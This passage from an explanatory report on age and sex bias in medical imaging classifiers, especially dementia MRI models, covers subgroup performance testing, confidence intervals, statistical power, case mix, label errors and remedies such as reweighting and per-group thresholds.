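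A team can also give age to the model as an input or remove its effect from the measurements first. Dukart and colleagues estimated the yearly change in each part of the brain from healthy people alone, because patients' changes also reflect the disease, and then used these estimates to remove the effect of age from everyone's measurements. In the invented hippocampus example, adjusting everyone to age 72 changes the healthy 84-year-old's volume from 5.8 ml to 6.4 ml and the ill 60-year-old's from 6.0 ml to 5.4 ml. The cut-off of 5.9 ml then classifies both correctly.

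Falahati and colleagues compared the two methods on the same people:

| Method | Accuracy | People misclassified, of 637 | Average age of flagged controls | Average age of missed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age ignored | 86.7% | 85 | 79.1 | 73.3 |
| Age as an input | 87.3% | 81 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Effect of age removed | 88.2% | 75 | 75.3 | 76.3 |

Accuracy rose only slightly, but the errors no longer fell mainly on older controls and younger patients. Removing the effect of age did better here, but these patients and controls had almost the same average age. If the patients had been much older, using age as an input would have given the model the shortcut directly. Removing the effect of age depends on healthy people across the whole age range, because otherwise the yearly change has to be extrapolated. Like scanner harmonisation, it also suits measurements better than whole scans.

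For a classifier, the best starting point is therefore to match ages within each diagnosis and then, if the model uses measurements, remove the remaining effect of age. Neither step makes up for missing examples, so the team should also state an age limit for use, based on the number of ill and healthy people in each age band. The invented training set includes 80 people under 65, but only ten of them are patients, so it supports a limit of 65 and over. A stated limit protects patients only if the software enforces it, for example by giving no score for a 58-year-old.

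## Comparing performance between subgroups to check for bias

A balanced training set does not guarantee equal results, and a skewed one does not always produce unequal results. A team therefore has to measure the finished model's performance in each subgroup:

1. Choose the subgroups, the metrics and the decision threshold before looking at any test results.
2. Keep one scan per participant in the test set, chosen by a fixed rule such as the first visit.
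3. Calculate each metric in each subgroup, with a confidence interval based on the number of participants.
4. Calculate the gap between two subgroups, with an interval for the gap itself.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons.
6. Repeat the comparison for combinations of age and sex.

### Choosing the subgroups and metrics

In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), Barocas, Krones and colleagues point out that the choices made in designing a subgroup comparison influence its results, and they ask teams to document those choices. If a team tries age cut-offs of 70, 72, 75 and 80 and reports the one with the largest gap, part of that gap will be due to chance.

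The metric should depend on what doctors will do with the score. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, choose metrics this way for several hospital decisions. For an alarm that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they choose the rate of missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because delayed treatment can be fatal. For a model used to decide who sees a dementia specialist, a missed case delays the diagnosis and a false alarm uses up an appointment, so sensitivity would come first, with specificity reported beside it.

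Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing subgroups because it depends on how common the disease is in each one. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Among images that showed a collapsed lung, accuracy was 95%, the highest of any recorded subgroup, but sensitivity was 39%, the lowest.

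### How little nine patients can show

Suppose a test set includes 18 people with Alzheimer's disease, half of them women, as in each test set of Klingenberg and colleagues. The model detects seven of the nine women, a sensitivity of 78%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For a share p measured in n people, the Wilson interval works well even when n is small:

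centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]

With p = 7/9, n = 9 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs from 45% to 94%, so the model might miss as few as one ill woman in 16 or more than half of them. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√[p(1 − p)/n], gives 51% to 105%, but sensitivity can't exceed 100%. If the model had detected all nine women, the simpler formula would give an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 70% to 100%.

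For the AUC, most teams use the bootstrap. They redraw the subgroup's participants with replacement about 2,000 times, recalculate the AUC each time and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The bootstrap also fails in very small groups. If the model detected all nine women, every redraw would show a sensitivity of 100%.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for calculating confidence intervals on 24 imaging tasks. A reliable interval needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and the task.

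### Testing the gap itself

Comparing two intervals by eye can mislead. Suppose a model detects 134 of 160 ill women (84%) and 114 of 160 ill men (71%). The Wilson intervals are 77% to 89% for the women and 64% to 78% for the men, so they overlap. But the interval for the gap is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

which runs from 3 to 22 points. It excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant. For the AUC, the team can bootstrap women and men separately, subtract one AUC from the other in each repetition, and take the middle 95% of the differences.

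The same arithmetic shows how many people a test needs. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a gap that really exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of ill people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Klingenberg and colleagues found average sensitivities of 84% for women and 71% for men. For these values, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.340 / 0.0169, or about 160 ill people of each sex. The table applies the formula to other test sizes, though it is only a rough approximation in the first row.

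| Ill people of each sex | Chance of detecting a gap of 84% against 71% | Smallest gap below 84% that the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 55 points |
| 25 | 20% | 35 points |
| 63 | 42% | 21 points |
| 160 | 80% | 13 points |
| 500 | over 99% | 7 points |

With nine ill people of each sex, a model could detect 84% of the women and only about 30% of the men, and a statistical test would still miss the gap one time in five. The ADNI sample that Petersen and colleagues used included only 154 women with Alzheimer's disease, so testing the model on all of them would fall just short of 160 and leave none for training.

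Sensitivity is measured only in people who have the disease. Roy and colleagues note that the sample size that matters is the number of ill people in the smaller subgroup, not the size of the whole test set. In a clinic where a quarter of patients have the disease, a team would need to test about 1,280 people to find 160 ill people of each sex. Gaps in specificity are often smaller, so detecting them takes more people. Detecting a difference between 91.4% and 87.0% takes about 780 healthy people of each sex.

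### Correcting for many comparisons

A team that compares four pairs of subgroups on five metrics makes 20 tests. If the model performed equally well in every subgroup and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0025 here. Detecting the difference between 84% and 71% in the example would then take about 300 ill people of each sex instead of 160, so teams have good reason to choose a few comparisons in advance.

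Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of any false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Roy and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false positives among the reported gaps. It detects more real gaps than Bonferroni's correction but also produces more false positives. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) describes a third approach, by Cherian and Candès, which uses a bootstrap to give guarantees that hold for all subgroups at once.

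The gap between the best and worst subgroups tends to be large even when the model performs equally well for all of them, so it needs careful interpretation. If five subgroups each had 25 ill people and a true sensitivity of 80%, chance alone would separate the highest and lowest measured sensitivities by about 19 percentage points on average.

### Why more training runs do not replace patients

Researchers often train a model many times and compare the average scores for women and men. This makes the averages precise, but only for the people in the test set. If two of the nine women in a test set have unusual brains, all 50 models will be tested on those same two women.

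Klingenberg and colleagues used ten different test sets, which is better, but each of their balanced samples had only 63 ill people of each sex, and their significance tests treated 50 training runs as independent. The spread between those runs gives an interval of about 6 to 19 points for the gap in sensitivity, whereas a calculation based on 63 people of each sex gives −2 to 27 points. The gap may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published significance level suggests.

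*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes studies in which changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, caused large swings in measured fairness. Repeating the training with different seeds measures this uncertainty about the training method, which André and colleagues distinguish from the uncertainty about one finished model. A hospital installs one finished model, so it needs an estimate of the second kind.

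A team with little data can use many training runs and still count each person once. In *A4-MR*, Dsouza, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly split their ADNI sample into training and test sets 50 times, averaged each person's score over the runs in which that person was in the test set, and then bootstrapped the patients.

The method also allows a paired comparison, in which two models score the same patients. Differences between patients then largely cancel out, so the comparison is more precise than one between two groups of people. Dsouza and colleagues compared a classifier trained only on women with one trained only on men. Their AUCs for Alzheimer's disease were 0.828 and 0.848, respectively, when tested on women, and 0.853 and 0.859 when tested on men. Neither difference was significant, and the classifier trained on everyone did better than both, partly because it had more training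 data.

### Crossing age with sex

In the invented data set used earlier to show how totals can hide a gap, only five of the 200 people with Alzheimer's disease were women aged 75 or over. If a model missed those five and detected everyone else, its sensitivity would be 95% for women, 100% for men and 92% for people aged 75 or over. Only a table that broke sensitivity down by age and sex together would show that it was zero for women aged 75 or over.

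*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) examined how often a model labelled chest X-rays of ill patients as normal. The rate of this error differed more between subgroups defined by several traits than between groups defined by one, and Black women were among the patients most often affected.

Subgroups that combine attributes such as age and sex are small, and some are too small to provide evidence of bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a model's decisions in a group of a given size must be to count as evidence of bias. In a simplified version for sensitivity, suppose a model misses 29% of ill men. The chance that it misses both men in a subgroup of two is 0.29², or 8%, so no result from that subgroup could be significant at the 5% level. In a subgroup of three, the chance of missing all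 of them is 2%, so that result would count as evidence, but missing two would not.

A team that finds no performance gap in a subgroup of five people has learned very little. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tested a procedure for confirming gaps on non-image data with a planted gap of 0.15. The procedure confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five people and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating an unconfirmed subgroup as unresolved and reporting the raw gap, its interval and the number of people in the subgroup. The team can collect more data or merge neighbouring groups, for example by combining women aged 75 to 84 with those aged 85 and over. Merging may hide a problem at the oldest ages, so the team should still report the counts for the separate bands.

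### "No significant difference" is not equal performance

Roy and colleagues give three possible reasons why a team might find no performance gap between subgroups: there is none, the team examined the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small. The result looks the same in each case. For instance, Wang and colleagues report no significant gap after careful training, but there could still be a gap too small to detect with their data.

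Dsouza and colleagues found no significant gap in AUC between the sexes among 339 people with Alzheimer's disease and 521 healthy people in ADNI. The AUC was 0.870 for women and 0.892 for men. If half of each diagnostic group were women, Hanley and McNeil's standard formula would give a 95% confidence interval for the gap from about 3 points in favour of women to 7 points in favour of men. The study therefore rules out a very large gap, but not a five-point gap in favour of men.

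To claim equal performance, a team has to decide in advance how large a gap it would accept, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin. This takes far more people than finding a large gap. If the sensitivity is 84% in both sexes and the margin is five points, the team needs about 1,100 ill people of each sex for an 80% chance of showing this. Few dementia collections are that large, so in most studies the team can only report which gaps it has ruled out.

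### Equal AUC, unequal errors

Adding the same amount to every score in a subgroup changes its error rates at a fixed threshold but not its AUC. Suppose that younger people's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for healthy people and 1.73 for ill people, which gives an AUC of 0.89. If older people's scores follow the same curves shifted up by 0.7, their AUC is also 0.89. But with a shared threshold of 1.3, sensitivity is 67% for younger people and 87% for older people, and the false-alarm rates are 10% and 27%.

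The A4-MR study found this pattern in real scans. A4-MR is a large model that researchers at GE HealthCare pretrained on about 50,000 MRI studies of many parts of the body. Dsouza and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output to tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition. The AUC was almost the same at every age: 0.889 under 70, 0.888 from 70 to 79, and 0.899 from 80. They then applied one threshold to everyone:

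| | Under 70 | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 57% | 83% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 17% |

The classifier missed 43% of younger patients and 17% of older ones. Every model that Dsouza and colleagues tested on ADNI flagged older people more often than younger ones, which fits earlier evidence that healthy ageing resembles disease.

The threshold also produced different error rates across scanners. Sensitivity was 14.9 points lower and the false-alarm rate 10.5 points lower for people scanned at 3 tesla, in ADNI's second phase and ADNI-GO, than for people scanned at 1.5 tesla in the first phase. These groups also differ in age, diagnosis and image processing, so magnet strength may not be the whole cause. A4-MR's errors did not vary with sex, but the sensitivity of another pretrained model, BrainIAC, was 29.5 points higher for men than for women.

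A subgroup comparison should include sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the clinic will use. The team should set that threshold on the validation set, because a threshold chosen on the test set would fit the test participants too well.

### When the patients differ, not the model

A model can score differently in two subgroups even if it treats identical patients identically, because the patients in those subgroups differ. For example, if a model detects 60% of mild cases and 90% of moderate cases in both sexes, its overall sensitivity will be lower in the sex with the larger share of mild cases.

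| | Mild cases | Moderate cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 70% | 81% |
| Men | 70% | 30% | 69% |

The 12-point gap comes entirely from the stage of the disease. If both groups had equal numbers of mild and moderate cases, both sensitivities would be 75%. Statisticians call the makeup of a patient group its case mix. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that even the best possible model usually performs differently across subgroups whose patients differ, and concludes that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness.

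One way to account for case mix is to resample the test set. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) drew images at random from the original test set, with replacement, so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease rates. They tested models on two American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, with a single threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 20% over all patients. The two labels were pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and "no finding", for which a false positive was an ill patient whom the model called normal. The table gives the results for Black patients.

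| Label and collection | False-positive rate before matching | After matching | Sensitivity before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 23% | 20% | 84% | 81% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 25% | 21% | 80% | 77% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 16% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 15% | 16% | 79% | 80% |

After matching, most of the excess false positives for "no finding" disappeared, so they probably came from the makeup of the test set. The gaps also depended on the test collection rather than the training collection when Glocker and colleagues tested each model on the other collection, which supports this explanation. A gap remained after matching for pleural effusion, where the CheXpert model detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in white patients.

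One problem with the method is that balancing one trait can unbalance another. The CheXpert model's sensitivity for "no finding" was 79% in both sexes before matching by race, but 78% for women and 82% for men afterwards.

Matching can also make results look more certain than they are. In CheXpert, the interval for Black patients' sensitivity for "no finding" narrowed from 80–88% before matching to 80–82% after it, even though matching only drew the same images more often. Teams that use matching should bootstrap the original participants and repeat the matching within each draw.

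Some performance gaps between subgroups remain in matched test sets. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested a large pretrained model on matched CheXpert test sets, measuring performance as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Classifiers built on the model scored 10.7% to 11.6% lower for pleural effusion in Black patients than their average over all subgroups. For "no finding", they scored 6.8% to 7.8% lower in women. A network trained directly on CheXpert had smaller gaps on the same test sets, so the test sets alone cannot explain the pretrained model's larger gaps.

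A common objection to matching is that it removes differences that patients really face. If the women at a clinic are older than the men, the model may raise more false alarms among women. Matching by age would remove this gap from the report, but the women would still get the false alarms. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* acknowledges that the cause of a gap may not matter to the patients it harms. But correcting the gap requires knowing its cause because, as noted earlier, a new threshold cannot repair wrong labels.

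Pfohl and colleagues recommend using both a plain comparison and a controlled one. The plain comparison estimates the errors each group will experience if the test set resembles the clinic's patients. The controlled comparison tests whether the model treats similar patients alike.

Neither approach is reliable if entry into the data set depends on both the disease and the subgroup. ADNI's exclusion of people with blood-vessel disease in the brain probably removes more men than women. Its ill men may therefore be a more selected group than its ill women, and matching within ADNI cannot correct for the men who were excluded.

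### When the labels are wrong more often in one group

A subgroup comparison treats the diagnoses in the test set as correct. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men have a disease and another 100 of each are healthy. Doctors diagnose all the ill men but miss 20 of the ill women, so the data list 80 women as ill and 120 as healthy. Consider two models:

- Model A detects 90% of ill people of both sexes and raises false alarms in 10% of healthy people. Among the 120 women listed as healthy, it flags 18 of the 20 whom the doctors missed and 10 of the others. Its false-alarm rate seems to be 23% for women and 10% for men.
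- Model B has learned the doctors' habits. It flags 90% of the women whom doctors call ill and 10% of those they call healthy, so it seems to perform equally well in both sexes. In fact it detects 74 of the 100 ill women and 90 of the 100 ill men.

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* argues that a random split of chest X-ray data gives the test set the same wrong labels as the training set, so comparing performance between subgroups makes a fair model look biased and a biased model look fair. Glocker and colleagues (2023) add that matching cannot correct wrong labels, so someone has to examine the cases again.

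In dementia research, memory tests could cause such errors, because women's advantage in verbal memory may delay their diagnosis. *Relationship of sex differences in cortical thickness and memory* found this advantage in ADNI, among both healthy people and those with mild cognitive impairment. Some women listed as healthy in ADNI may therefore already have the disease.

A team can check for this by comparing the clinical labels with evidence that does not depend on memory, such as amyloid scans or autopsies. If women labeled healthy have amyloid more often than men of the same age labeled healthy, the labels may be less accurate for women. This check is also imperfect, because many older people have amyloid without dementia.

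### Head motion and head shape

A performance gap between women and men may come from something that differs between them on average. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How does machine learning bias in prediction of behavioral phenotypes*, looked for such factors in three groups of young people, with 4,278, 432 and 784 participants. They predicted more than 100 behavioural measures from brain data and tested whether the size of the prediction errors was related to eight characteristics of the participants and their scans. Head motion, head shape and sex or gender were consistently related to the errors for several measures. In the two groups of children and adolescents, predictions of mental health and of social and emotional traits were especially prone to such errors.

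These are associations, and they concern behaviour in young people, not the diagnosis of dementia. They still suggest a useful check. Movement blurs a scan, and a blurred scan can make the cortex look thinner. If ill men move more than ill women, part of a gap between the sexes may be a gap between sharp and blurred scans. The team can fit a regression across participants:

error = a + b₁ × sex + b₂ × motion + b₃ × head size + b₄ × age

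If b₁ is close to zero once the other terms are included, the recorded traits account for most of the gap. Women and men differ so much in head size that the regression may not be able to separate the effect of sex from that of head size. Even if the traits explained the whole gap, women and men would still have different error rates in the clinic, but the explanation might suggest a practical fix, such as repeating blurred scans.

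### What a subgroup comparison cannot show

Comparing subgroups gives no information about people outside the test set. ADNI enrols nobody under 55, so no analysis of ADNI data can show how a model performs on a 48-year-old.

Comparing performance between subgroups also misses groups that nobody recorded. Bissoto and colleagues clustered 22,281 X-ray images into 15 groups using the model's predictions and image features from a second network.

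| | Groups from recorded traits | Groups found by clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Range of accuracy | 0.80–0.95 | 0.61–0.92 |
| Range of sensitivity | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |

The type of image explained many of the new groups better than the patient's sex or race did. Pacemakers were common in one of the groups where the model performed worst. Bissoto and colleagues had pacemaker labels for only 200 test images, so a standard comparison would probably have missed this. But the method creates part of the performance gaps itself, because it uses the model's predictions to form the groups. In the most extreme group, the model flagged nearly every image, which gave a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. These groups are good places to look for faults, but their gaps should not be compared in size with a gap between women and men.

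Comparing performance between subgroups does not show what caused a gap. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic meant to identify the cause and tested it on artificial patient records in which they had planted a known cause. It was right in all 144 cases when they gave it the correct list of suspect features. When the list was wrong, it found none of 48 planted causes and did not indicate that it had failed.

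*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a more direct approach, which is to train versions of a model that encode more or less information about a trait such as age, then check whether the performance gap between subgroups changes as that information increases or decreases. If it does, the model is probably using the trait, or something closely tied to it, as a shortcut.

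### Testing with planted biases

Real scans contain many biases at once, and no one knows the true size of any of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating artificial scans with a bias they have chosen. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) generated 2,002 artificial brain scans by deforming a template brain. Each simulated person had their own brain shape, and about half also had a simulated disease, a small deformation of the left insular cortex.

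The researchers then added a second deformation, unrelated to the disease, to 70% of the ill people and 30% of the healthy ones, which gave the model a possible shortcut. They made three versions of the same simulated people: one without the second deformation, one with it next to the disease region, and one with it in the opposite half of the brain. They trained a CNN on each version with five random seeds and got these results. In the first row, the marked group is the people who have the second deformation in the other two versions.

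| Second deformation | Overall accuracy | Sensitivity, marked group | Sensitivity, others | False-alarm rate, marked group | False-alarm rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 85.4% | 86.5% | 15.3% | 16.4% |
| Near the disease | 87.7% | 93.9% | 73.5% | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Far from the disease | 86.8% | 89.6% | 73.2% | 19.4% | 8.6% |

The networks used the shortcut. They missed about 27% of ill people without the mark, up from 14%, and raised more false alarms in healthy people with it. Overall accuracy still rose by two to three points, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have preferred the biased data. The three versions contain the same people, so the second deformation is the only possible cause of the change. Comparisons of real women and men cannot isolate a cause in this way. Stanley and colleagues tested only one type of network, and their deformations do not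 imitate any real group of patients, so the size of the gaps does not apply to clinics.

A team can also test its procedure by creating an artificial gap. It takes the real test results, changes randomly chosen detections among men into misses until sensitivity for men falls by 13 points, and runs all six steps. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often the procedure would report such a gap. If it does so only 20% of the time, the team needs more ill participants before finding no gap can be reassuring.

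## Choosing a remedy for an imbalance

A subgroup comparison can show that a model does worse on men or on older patients, but not how to reduce the difference. Remedies can change the training data, how the model learns, or how the clinic uses its scores.

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | Needs each new patient's age or sex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit people from the rare group | Adds brains the model has never trained on | Money and years of work | No |
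| Drop people from the common group | Evens out the numbers | Throws away data | No |
| Oversample or reweight | Makes the rare group count for more in training | Relies heavily on a few people | No |
| Hide the trait | Penalises internal features that reveal age or sex | Can remove signs of disease too | No |
| Set a threshold for each group | Changes the score at which a scan counts as abnormal | Unreliable in small groups | Yes |
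| Train a separate model for each group | Lets each model learn its own group's patterns | Each model has fewer examples | Yes |

All six remedies require knowing the imbalanced trait for the people in the training or validation data. The last two also require it for each new patient. Most clinics record age and sex, but software that receives only the image cannot use those two remedies.

### Dropping, reweighting and recruiting

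The invented data set of 400 people from the composition audit shows how the data remedies differ. Of its women aged 75 or over, five were ill and 70 were healthy.

If the team drops people until each combination of age and sex has as many ill people as healthy ones, 240 of the 400 remain, and the share of older women falls from 19% to 4%.

Reweighting keeps everyone and multiplies each person's error by a weight. The standard formula for a person in group g with diagnosis y is

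weight = (people in g × people with y) / (all people × people in g with y)

Each of the five ill older women gets a weight of 75 × 200 / (400 × 5) = 7.5, and each healthy older woman gets 0.54. Older women still make up 19% of the total weight, and belonging to that group no longer predicts the diagnosis. But the effective sample is 236 people by Kish's formula, about the same as after dropping. The model also still learns how Alzheimer's disease looks in older women from five brains, which it may memorise. Oversampling, which draws the same scans more often, has the same limit.

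Repeating images from the smaller group can add little. *Parkinson's Disease Recognition Using Decorrelated Convolutional Neural Networks* (Patil and Ford, 2024) used functional MRI scans from 164 patients and only 19 healthy people. The patients had nine times as many images, and repeating the healthy people's images to match that number raised balanced accuracy on slices from 50% to 53%.

Recruiting 65 more older women with the disease would fix both the imbalance and the shortage. No other remedy adds information about the group or helps if the group is missing altogether.

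### The best case for reweighting

Reweighting works best when a trait is common but linked to the diagnosis. Stanley and colleagues tested it on their artificial brain scans, in which 70% of ill people and 30% of healthy people had a harmless extra deformation. The formula gives ill people a weight of 0.71 if they have the deformation and 1.67 if they don't. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, between people with and without the deformation, minus the small gaps that existed before the researchers added it.

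| Method | Sensitivity gap, deformation near the disease | False-alarm gap, near | Sensitivity gap, far from the disease | False-alarm gap, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.1 | 20.3 | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| Reweighting | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Hiding the trait | 12.2 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

Reweighting removed almost all of the gap, and overall accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training. Conditions were ideal because the researchers knew which trait caused the problem and had hundreds of people in every combination of trait and diagnosis.

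Teams often know only that a model performs differently for women and men. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Balancing the sexes did not help. Later work found that the model had used chest drains and heart-monitor wires as signs of disease, and that women and men differed in how often they had them. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

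The study then built data sets with the same structure. In the X-ray version, a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the other. Half the images of each sex showed disease, so reweighting by sex and diagnosis would give every image a weight of 1 and change nothing. Reweighting by pacemaker and diagnosis would give a weight of 0.57 to images where the two match and 4 to the rest.

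Across four data sets and four remedies, some ways of grouping the data gave much better results than ordinary training, and others gave worse results. A gap between women and men is therefore not enough reason to reweight by sex. A team working with brain scans should first check whether the women and men differ in scanner, hospital or stage of disease.

### When a larger share of a rare group helps

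The argument for balancing a rare group is that a model needs training examples of people whose images differ from the majority's. The chest X-ray experiments on women and men and the formula from Rolf and colleagues both support this.

The argument against relying on rebalancing is that its benefit varies greatly. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, published in December 2025, Alloula and colleagues changed a group's share of the training set in steps of 10% while keeping the set the same size. Including older patients in the training set made no difference for older patients' chest X-rays. For skin images from one source, accuracy was almost 10 points lower when the training set had no images from that source.

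They explain the variation with the bound described earlier. Under that bound, a new mix can change a group's accuracy by at most the change in overall accuracy plus twice the distance between the groups in the pretrained model's internal features.

The proof assumes that the features stay fixed and only the last layer is retrained, so it does not cover the largest effects, which came from retraining the whole network. The table gives the change in a group's balanced accuracy, in points, as its share rises from 0% to 100%, estimated from a straight line fitted to the results.

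| Images | Trait | Whole network retrained | Only the last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin | Place on the body | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Skin | Sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin | Age | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Chest X-ray | Angle of the view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-ray | Age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chest X-ray | Sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Groups that lay further apart remained more sensitive to the mix when the researchers retrained the whole network or trained one from scratch, but in those cases the bound no longer guarantees a small effect. The slopes were about twice as steep near the ends of the range, so the first few examples of a missing group help more than later ones.

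None of the study's data sets contained brain scans. A brain model that starts from pretrained features may behave the same way, but age may matter more in brain MRI than it did in chest X-rays, because healthy ageing resembles dementia.

### Measuring the separation before paying for new data

A team with a pretrained model can estimate the distance from scans it already has. The following steps adapt the method of Alloula and colleagues:

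1. Run one scan per participant through the model, using people it did not train on, and save the numbers in the layer just before the output. There may be a thousand of them per scan.
2. Separate ill people from healthy people. Compare the groups only within each diagnosis, so that a difference in prevalence does not look like a difference in features.
3. For each of the numbers, draw a histogram for each group and calculate distance = ½ × Σ |share of group A in the bin − share of group B in the bin|. The result lies between 0 and 1.
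4. Average the distances over all the numbers and then over the two diagnoses.
5. Split the same people at random into groups of the same sizes and repeat the calculation many times.
6. Do the same for age band, sex, scanner and hospital, and rank the traits by how far each one exceeds its random splits.
7. Train on two or three different mixes of the existing data to confirm that the top trait matters.

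The random splits are essential because small samples exaggerate the distance. With 25 people in each group and the original study's 50 bins, two samples from the same bell curve would be about 0.6 apart by chance. With 10 bins, they would be about 0.3 apart. In the skin-image test set, which had only 1,000 images, even random groups were more than 0.25 apart, which made the bound too loose to be useful.

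Suppose a team finds a distance of 0.47 between people under and over 80, 0.32 between the sexes, and 0.30 between random halves. It should look for more people over 80 before more women, because the distance between the sexes is close to the distance between random halves. In two large chest X-ray models, this kind of ranking correctly predicted that balancing view angle would help more than balancing sex. The gain was about three points.

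### Hiding the trait from the model

Trait-hiding usually adds a second network that learns to predict age or sex from the main model's internal features. The main model learns to diagnose the disease while making the second network fail. The second network is not needed after training, so the clinic does not have to supply the patient's age or sex.

Zhao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this on real brain scans. The age-hiding version of their HIV model detected far more of the younger patients, as described earlier, and also more of the older ones, 76% instead of 66%. The main drawback was that false alarms among younger healthy people rose from about 17% to 25%.

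Their method depended on choosing the right people to train the second network. They used only healthy people, so the main model learned to ignore normal ageing but could still use changes that HIV causes. In another experiment, they trained the main model to predict sex from the scans of 674 adolescents while ignoring how far puberty had advanced. Balanced accuracy on a matched subset was 87.3% without this adjustment. It rose slightly to 88.5% when the second network was trained on boys, but fell to 84.3% when it was trained on girls and 83.3% when it was trained on everyone.

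Other studies found less benefit from hiding group or age information from a model. Stanley and colleagues reduced their network's ability to identify the group to chance, yet more than half of the sensitivity gap remained when the deformation was close to the disease. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) measured how much a chest X-ray model's error rates changed with each decade of age. When the model was trained to hide age, the change was 21.7% with no added age skew in the data and 32.2% at the strongest skew. Ordinary training averaged 32.3%, so hiding age had almost no benefit at the strongest skew.

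Hiding a trait can also remove information the model needs. When Alloula and colleagues made a model's features more similar across groups of chest X-rays, the share of each group in training stopped mattering, but overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. Before that, changing the mix had shifted accuracy by only about one point. The risk may be greater in brain MRI, where Avci and colleagues found that networks rely mainly on anatomy to predict age, sex and race, because a model also needs anatomy to detect dementia.

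Penalising a model for using features related to a trait cannot repair data in which that trait and the diagnosis almost coincide. Patil and Ford added 215 healthy people from a second study, scanned with different settings, to their 164 patients and 19 healthy people. An ordinary network then reached 94.7% accuracy. A rule that called everyone from the first study ill and everyone from the second healthy would be right for 379 of the 398 people, or 95.2%. When they penalised features related to the scanner, accuracy in two versions of the network fell to 80.5% and 77.8%, and a classifier could still identify the scanner more than 80% of the time. They also treated follow-up scans of the same person as independent, so even the lower figures may be too high. The experiment concerned scanners, but the same difficulty would arise with age if nearly all the patients were old and nearly all the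 controls young.

### Thresholds and separate models

If a model ranks patients equally well in two groups but its scores run higher in one, new thresholds are the cheapest remedy. In the earlier invented example, where older people's scores were 0.7 higher, a shared threshold of 1.3 gave a sensitivity of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 10% in younger people, against 87% and 27% in older people. The team has two ways to make the groups equal:

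- Raise the threshold for older people to 2.0, which gives both groups 67% and 10%.
- Lower the threshold for younger people to 0.6, which gives both groups 87% and 27%.

The first misses more ill people, and the second raises more false alarms. Which is better depends on whether a missed case or an unnecessary appointment does more harm.

Setting a separate threshold for each group cannot fix a difference in AUC, such as the one Klingenberg and colleagues found between women and men. Separate thresholds for age groups can also change a person's result at a birthday. If the threshold is 1.3 below age 70 and 2.0 from 70, a person with a score of 1.6 would be flagged at 69 and cleared at 70. A threshold that rises smoothly with age is more sensible.

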